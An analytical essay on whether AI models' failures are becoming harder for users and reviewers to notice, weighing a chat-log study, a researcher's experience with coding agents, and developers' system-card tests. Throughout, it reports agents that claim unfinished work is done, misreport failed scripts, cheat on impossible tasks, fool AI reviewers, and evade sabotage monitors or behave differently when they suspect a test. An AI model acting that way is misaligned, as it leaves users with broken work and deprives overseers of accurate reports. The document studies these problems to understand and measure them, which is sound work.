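The drop from 80% to 40% in that example is invented, but the argument that stakes can rise while failure rates fall depends on reviewers actually noticing a smaller share of a newer system's failures. For ordinary chat, decent data suggest that silent failures have become rarer. For long and difficult tasks, where a silent failure can do more harm, the evidence is mostly one experienced user's account and developers' tests of their own models.

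### What users let pass in 100,000 conversations

In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof used AI models to label 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT chats from April 2023 to May 2024. As in the study of fluent users, a failure counted as visible only if the user reacted to it.

Of the 62,557 conversations labeled as having a failure, the failure was invisible in 49,368 (79%), visible in 7,632 (12%), and a mixture of the two in 5,557 (9%).

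Potts and Sudhof sorted the invisible failures into eight types, and one conversation can belong to several. In the most common type, the walkaway, the user stops writing even though the AI hasn't resolved the request. In a silent mismatch, the AI gives a competent answer to a question the user didn't ask. For example, a worker who asks for last month's travel costs might mean the trips she took but get a correct total for the trips she booked. In a confidence trap, the AI states something false with complete certainty and the user accepts it, as the office worker accepted $635.50. Each of these three types was more common than visible failure.

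The walkaway category is the least useful for judging whether people notice failures, because it would include the shop owner who closed the window on a useless answer. In a confidence trap, the user was fooled, or at least carried on as if the answer were right.

The 79% figure also depends heavily on short conversations. In 63% of the sample, the user wrote one message and got one reply. A user who never writes again can't correct anything, so nearly every failure in these conversations was bound to count as invisible. In longer conversations, 50% of failures were invisible.

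Potts and Sudhof also raised the share of silent failures by leaving out conversations in which ChatGPT refused immediately, usually because the input was invalid. This was reasonable, since those conversations left nothing further to analyse, but some of the refusals may have been needless, and an immediate refusal is the most self-evident kind of failure.

To label the failures, three AI models first checked each conversation for 63 signals, such as the AI contradicting itself or the user expressing frustration. Claude Opus 4.6 then read a short report of those signals, without seeing the conversation, and decided whether there had been a failure and of what sort. When GPT-5.4 did the same, the two agreed on 94% of the labels, compared with 86% when both read the conversations directly. Part of that gain must come from both models working from the same report, so the 94% is better evidence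 that the labels are consistent than that they are correct.

Both researchers work for Bigspin AI, an AI analytics company, and they recommend their failure categories as a tool for monitoring AI products. A high share of invisible failures makes such a tool look more useful. But they have published their data and code, so anyone can check the labels.

### The same questions, put to newer models

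Because ChatGPT has changed a great deal since 2024, Potts and Sudhof had four newer models (GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6) answer 2,000 prompts from the one-message conversations. They labelled the new answers the same way as the old ones. The old answers failed 41.7% of the time, and each newer model failed less than 10% of the time.

Failures fell from 417 to fewer than 100 per 1,000 prompts. Even if users noticed none of the new failures, silent failures could have increased only if users had noticed more than three quarters of the old ones, and nothing in the chats suggests they did. The argument that the stakes have risen therefore probably fails for single questions in a chat window, unless each unnoticed failure now does roughly four times as much harm as before, perhaps because people ask about more serious matters.

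Potts and Sudhof also report that the vast majority of the newer models' failures were still invisible. But no user saw the new answers, so nobody could complain about them, and a failure could hardly count as visible. The experiment is good evidence of how many failures there are, but very little evidence of whether people would notice a smaller share of them.

The fall in failures may also be smaller than it looks. Opus 4.6 is far stronger than the models that wrote the old answers, but not far stronger than GPT-5.4 or itself, so it probably misses a larger share of the newer failures. If it caught 90% of the old failures but only half of the new ones, the true figures would be about 463 and fewer than 200 per 1,000, which is still a fall of more than half. There would be no improvement only if Opus 4.6 had missed nearly four fifths of the newer models' failures.

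The study's figures suggest that its labels are somewhat imprecise. If 79% of all failures were invisible, but only half of the failures in longer conversations were, then at least 57% of the one-message conversations in the large sample must have contained a failure. In the sample of 2,000, the figure was 41.7%. Chance can't explain a gap that big, so the labelling or the sampling must have differed. The direction of the trend is probably right, because the study used the same procedure for the old and new answers to the 2,000 prompts.

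The signals from the first stage show which problems went away. This table compares the original answers with those of Sonnet 4.6 on some of the signals that changed most.

| Signal | Original answers (of 2,000) | Sonnet 4.6 (of 2,000) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drifted off topic | 74 | 0 | −100% |
| Repeated itself | 7 | 0 | −100% |
| Conversation stalled | 167 | 8 | −95% |
| Answered without asking for clarification | 790 | 434 | −45% |
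| Made an assumption without saying so | 316 | 199 | −37% |
| Gave more than the user asked for | 344 | 558 | +62% |
| AI malfunction | 30 | 69 | +130% |

Users can easily recognise an answer that wanders off the topic or goes round in circles, and those problems have almost disappeared. Unstated assumptions are much harder to recognise, and they fell by only about a third. So the mix has shifted towards quieter problems, as expected from the second premise, though there are fewer of them. Malfunctions are an exception, since they would usually be obvious and they more than doubled. The widening of people's expectations of AI that Potts and Sudhof suggest can't explain this comparison, because the prompts were the same.

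The labels for the quieter problems are also the least reliable. The labelling models had a Cohen's kappa of 0.20 for unstated assumptions and 0.42 for drifting off topic, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

In the large sample, visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where users can complain that a program doesn't run, and silent mismatches with creative writing. How easily people notice a failure depends on the kind of work as well as the model. The 2,000 prompts are single questions from 2023 and 2024, and none asked an agent to work for hours and report back, so a comparison based on them can't show what has happened as people moved on to harder work.

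### Work that is hard to check

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes that sort of work in its April 2026 post *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. He gives agents long, difficult projects, often with one AI planning and others carrying out the parts. In his experience, they oversell what they have done, play down problems, and stop early while claiming to have finished. He thinks AI is getting better at making work look good faster than it is getting better at doing good work, especially where the work is hard to check. This restates the second premise and adds that quality is still rising.

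In one of Greenblatt's examples, an agent ran a script to set up some new computers. The script printed errors showing that it had failed, but the agent reported that the job was done. Greenblatt found out only when he tried to use the machines.

In a longer example, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to restructure a program so that a user could interrupt it at various points. The agent wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program running on the old ones. The existing tests still passed because nothing they tested had changed. In its summary, the agent presented keeping the old versions as a deliberate choice for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had done the restructuring, it said it hadn't.

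He reports the same response in many other cases. An agent that has just announced success will usually admit, if asked directly, that it skipped part of the task. This makes failures easier to notice, since the question takes a few seconds to type. Asking works when the agent has some record of what it left out. It wouldn't help with a sign error in a proof that the agent believes is correct. The user also has to think to ask, and someone who trusts the agent's summary has no reason to.

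Asking a second AI works less well. According to Greenblatt, AI reviewers usually give a reasonable picture of simple cases, but the first agent's write-up sometimes persuades them that the agent achieved something it didn't. Occasionally this happened even when he had told the reviewer to look for the exact kind of cheating that had occurred. Agents also made excuses to AI reviewers that they didn't make to him, such as a lack of time when there was no time limit.

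Selecting runs by a reviewer's scores can even favor the wrong ones, because runs that cheat tend to accomplish less but look better. Suppose one run in ten cheats, and a cheating run always gets the highest score. A single run then has a 10% chance of being a cheat, while the highest-scoring of ten runs has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Real reviewers aren't fooled every time, but Greenblatt sees more cheating when he uses approaches like this.

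This is one person's experience, and he is open about its limits. He mostly used Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and other people told him that OpenAI's coding agent oversold its work less. His tasks are unusually hard, difficult to check and autonomous, and he expects these problems to be less common in everyday programming with a person following along. In many of his examples, he can't tell whether the AI was misrepresenting its work or had made a mistake. He gives no count of how often any of it happened, though he says he saw cheating well over half the time on some kinds of task.

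The evidence that newer models fail more quietly is weaker than the evidence that models fail quietly at all. Greenblatt compares only two versions in detail. Opus 4.6 left tasks badly unfinished much less often than Opus 4.5, which he attributes mostly to its ability to hold five times as much text at once. He also saw much more cheating from Opus 4.6, but he had started giving it harder tasks at about the same time. He had not used earlier models in the same way, so he has no baseline for the claim that models have improved more at making their work look good than at doing it well. He bases that claim on repeatedly thinking a project was going well and later discovering that it wasn't.

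He does make a strong point about measuring trends. These problems show up mainly on tasks near the limit of what a model can do, and that limit moves as models improve. A developer that runs the same tests on each new model will find fewer failures each time, while a user who always gives the model the hardest task it might manage may see no change. Potts and Sudhof's old prompts are a fixed set of tests like the developer's, which is one reason their results and his can both be right.

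His forecasts are fairly optimistic. He gives about a 70% chance that within a year the behaviour will be greatly reduced, or at least no longer one of the main obstacles to using AI for his kind of work, and about a 45% chance that it will be almost entirely gone. The forecasts are for tasks as hard for future models as his are for today's. But he thinks similar behaviour will very likely persist on work where experts often disagree and checking the work is hardly easier than doing it. He also expects the versions that are easiest to notice and measure to improve first.

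### Replies from inside the AI companies

In a comment on *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an employee of an AI company accepted that the behaviour was real and said they now thought it was more common than they had before reading the post. They also wrote that they hadn't underrated its importance, but later edited the comment to withdraw that claim.

A few years ago, many safety researchers feared that AIs as capable as today's would pursue hostile goals, undermine their own training or hide their mistakes on purpose. The employee objected that current models don't do these things, and that what Greenblatt describes comes from crude habits that happened to work in training. Such habits are easier to detect and measure than a deliberate strategy, and they mainly make the AI less useful on certain tasks.

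The item on that list most relevant to silent failure is hiding mistakes on purpose. An agent that tried to hide its mistakes would lie when asked about them, so the simple question that works so well for Greenblatt would stop working. He mostly agreed with the employee here. He had not seen Opus 4.5 or 4.6 seriously try to cover anything up, and said he would have expected models that cheat as much as these to be less willing to admit it. But he was less sure that nobody would notice if it happened very rarely, and pointed out that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had done it.

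Neither of them disputes that a user can accept an unfinished job as finished. An AI can mislead a user as thoroughly by habit as by plan, so its intent matters mainly for how well follow-up checks work.

Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) takes a position between the two. Its curves sketch the author's intuitions from early 2026 and are not data. On this view, more capable models have also become better aligned on several measures, but not by enough to match the higher stakes of their capabilities, and dishonesty remains unsolved. The post also counts it as good news that models don't seem to collude, since this lets developers use one model to monitor another. Greenblatt's experience suggests that such monitoring can still fail, because a reviewer that isn't colluding can believe a misleading report.

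### How training could remove visible failures first

Developers improve a model partly by rewarding answers that are rated as good. The ratings may come from users pressing a thumbs-up button, paid raters, automated tests or other AIs, and they can only penalise the failures that the rater or test detects.

Suppose that out of 1,000 requests, the expenses assistant refuses 100 and gives a wrong total for 20. The graders recognise every refusal but only a tenth of the wrong totals. If each round of training halves the failures that graders always recognise, and reduces others in proportion to how often graders recognise them, it removes 50% of the remaining refusals but only 5% of the remaining wrong totals.

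| Per 1,000 requests | At the start | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 100 | 3.1 |
| Wrong totals | 20 | 15.5 |
| All failures | 120 | 18.6 |
| Wrong totals that graders don't recognise | 18 | 13.9 |
| Unrecognised share of all failures | 15% | 75% |

Most of the remaining failures are silent, but the assistant makes fewer silent errors than it did at the start. It has not learned to hide its mistakes, though anyone who looked only at the remaining failures would conclude that it had. Neglect of this kind can make the second premise true, but it can't by itself raise the stakes.

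Training can also turn self-evident failures into silent ones. Suppose an assistant is asked for the total on a receipt that is too blurred to read. If it says it can't read the receipt, a grader who wanted a total would mark that as a failure. If it guesses, the grader would accept a plausible guess nine times out of ten. Guessing earns more reward, so training favours it. If the assistant can't read the receipts in 50 requests out of 1,000 and used to say so every time, a version that always guesses could give up to 50 wrong totals while its recorded failures fell from 50 to about 5. More failures would go unnoticed, which could increase the harm they cause.

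The clearest experimental evidence that training can make failures harder to notice comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). Wen and colleagues trained small language models to win people's approval on reading-comprehension questions and programming tasks. The training made the models no better at the tasks, but the share of wrong answers that people accepted, when given a few minutes to check each one, rose by about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming. Those models were far weaker than today's, and developers now also train on many problems with answers that a program can check, where a persuasive wrong answer gets no reward.

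Later evidence points in a similar direction, though it doesn't measure the same thing. OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o in 2025 showed that training on users' ratings could produce flattery that the ratings then failed to catch. Gulf News' *AI that lies?* reported on an OpenAI study of deceptive models and the concern that punishing dishonesty may teach a model to lie more subtly. In the study's early experiments, deceptive outputs fell significantly when the model reviewed written rules against deception before answering, so training doesn't have to make failures quieter.

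Greenblatt suspects the same cause for the behavior he sees. His agents typically skipped the harder parts of a task, which no program could easily check, and he guesses that training had rewarded skipping parts that might fail obviously and not mentioning it. The agents were also reluctant to test their work from end to end and preferred small tests that were sure to pass, perhaps because a failing test had meant a low score in training. He labels these explanations as guesses, and only the developers know what their graders rewarded. He thinks developers have a commercial reason to fix the problem, since customers don't want unfinished work. That incentive is strongest when customers can tell that work is unfinished.

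### What the developers' own tests show

Some tests in developers' system cards measure false reports directly. Digital Applied (2026), in a summary of the card for Claude Fable 5 from June 2026, reports that 4.6% of Fable 5's code summaries were dishonest, against 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6. If users of coding agents have seen a similar improvement, a large class of false successes has nearly disappeared.

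Newer models may fail less quietly, but the comparison is between Fable 5 and a model from Anthropic's cheaper line, not Fable 5's closest predecessor. The test also counts only the dishonest summaries that its grader detected.

The same card also includes evidence from Anthropic's own use of the model. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) describes the card's review of 886 real sessions, which found six recurring patterns of failure. The model skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort, and it presented guesses as facts. The review doesn't provide a rate to compare with the 4.6%, but it shows that the behaviour Greenblatt described in April hadn't disappeared by June. Anthropic found these failures by reviewing the sessions afterwards, which few customers would do.

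Fable 5 was also easier to catch when it wrote down what it was doing. Digital Applied reports that in a test of secret sabotage, a monitor that could read the model's reasoning missed none of the attempts, but 9.2% went undetected when the model stopped narrating its steps. But in the incidents that Anthropic assessed in September, a monitor flagged far fewer of a model's actions when it could read the reasoning. Reasoning probably exposes a model that knows it is doing something wrong, but misleads the monitor when the model has convinced itself that the action is allowed.

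Claude models' honesty under pressure has gone up and down. The MASK benchmark measures how often a model resists being pushed into asserting something it believes to be false. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of Anthropic's results, gives scores of 90.3% for Opus 4.6, 89.1% for Sonnet 4.6 and 95.4% for Mythos Preview. The two 4.6 models scored lower than earlier models, and Mythos Preview reversed the decline. In September 2026, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as "less honest under pressure than recent Claude models". It more often followed instructions from the company deploying it to assert things it knew to be false. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the system card, adds that in Anthropic's automated tests of behaviour, Mythos 5.1's relative weaknesses were believing people who claimed to have authorisation and cooperating with misuse.

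The rate of cheating on impossible tasks has barely changed. When Anthropic gave Mythos Preview tasks that it couldn't complete honestly and clearly told it not to cheat, it cheated about 20% of the time, which Greenblatt notes is similar to earlier models. He finds this alarming because he assumes that Anthropic was trying to reduce the rate. The test is also a good place to look for silent failures, because the only honest result is an admission that the task can't be done.

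The newest Claude models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, came out on 9 November 2026. Anthropic says in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that testers found them to communicate more clearly than earlier Fable and Mythos models. Clearer writing could make a missing step easier to spot, but it could also make an account of work that didn't happen more convincing.

One exercise in the new system card comes close to testing this on long work, with teams of specialists using Mythos 5.2 on difficult research problems. In the passages that Mowshowitz quotes, graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Yet no report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic writes that Mythos 5.2, like previous models, shows "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as citing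 research that is only superficially relevant or overestimating how new a small variation is.

The amount of work in each report nearly doubled between two models, and the subtle errors remained. The specialists on the teams presumably did their best, but expert graders found weaknesses when they scored the results. This suggests that larger pieces of work now contain the same sort of error, so a reader has more pages to search. It doesn't show that the errors have become harder to notice, because nobody measured how many the teams caught while they were working.

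Test results also become harder to interpret when a model can tell that it is being tested. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal states to judge whether awareness of being tested had affected a real choice. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, it was judged to have done so in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. A model that behaves better when it suspects a test will have a lower failure rate in the system card than in real use. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't estimate the size of the effect, or even its direction. The models could in principle be behaving worse in tests, for instance by treating a scenario as a game with no real consequences.

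OpenAI's latest cards also show strong results on visible failures and less certainty about the rest. *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* (OpenAI, September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra gave safer responses to dangerous requests than GPT-5.6 Sol and refused fewer harmless ones. These are real gains for users, and tests can easily count refusals. The evidence on made-up facts, which are harder to notice, is thinner. In Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy say the card gives "barely any details" about OpenAI's internal test and leaves out even the number of questions.

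Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a caution, noted in the change log, that the absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. It advises readers to weigh that absence alongside the model's awareness of tests and the limits of monitoring. The card also has a section on cases where the model reasons about how someone will grade it. This reasoning warns the developer only if the model writes it down.

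The next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, did worse. OpenAI had planned to release it in October 2026 but shelved it in late September. According to Reuters, OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that it showed more deception and had more trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

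This counts against the expectation that each model will be more honest than the last. It also counts against a simple version of the opposite view, that models keep getting better at passing tests while their real behaviour gets worse. GPT-6.1 Astra failed the tests, so in this case they detected the deception before any customer relied on the model.

A developer that holds back the models that fail its tests will publish only models that passed them. Suppose a company trains 100 candidate models, 20 of which have a serious honesty problem, and its tests expose 15 of those. It releases the other 85, of which 5 have the problem. The proportion with the problem has fallen from 20% to about 6%, which benefits users. But the tests missed the problem in those 5 models, so their system cards don't warn users about it. Filtering didn't cause the problem in any of them, but it makes the published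 record show fewer failures than training produced.
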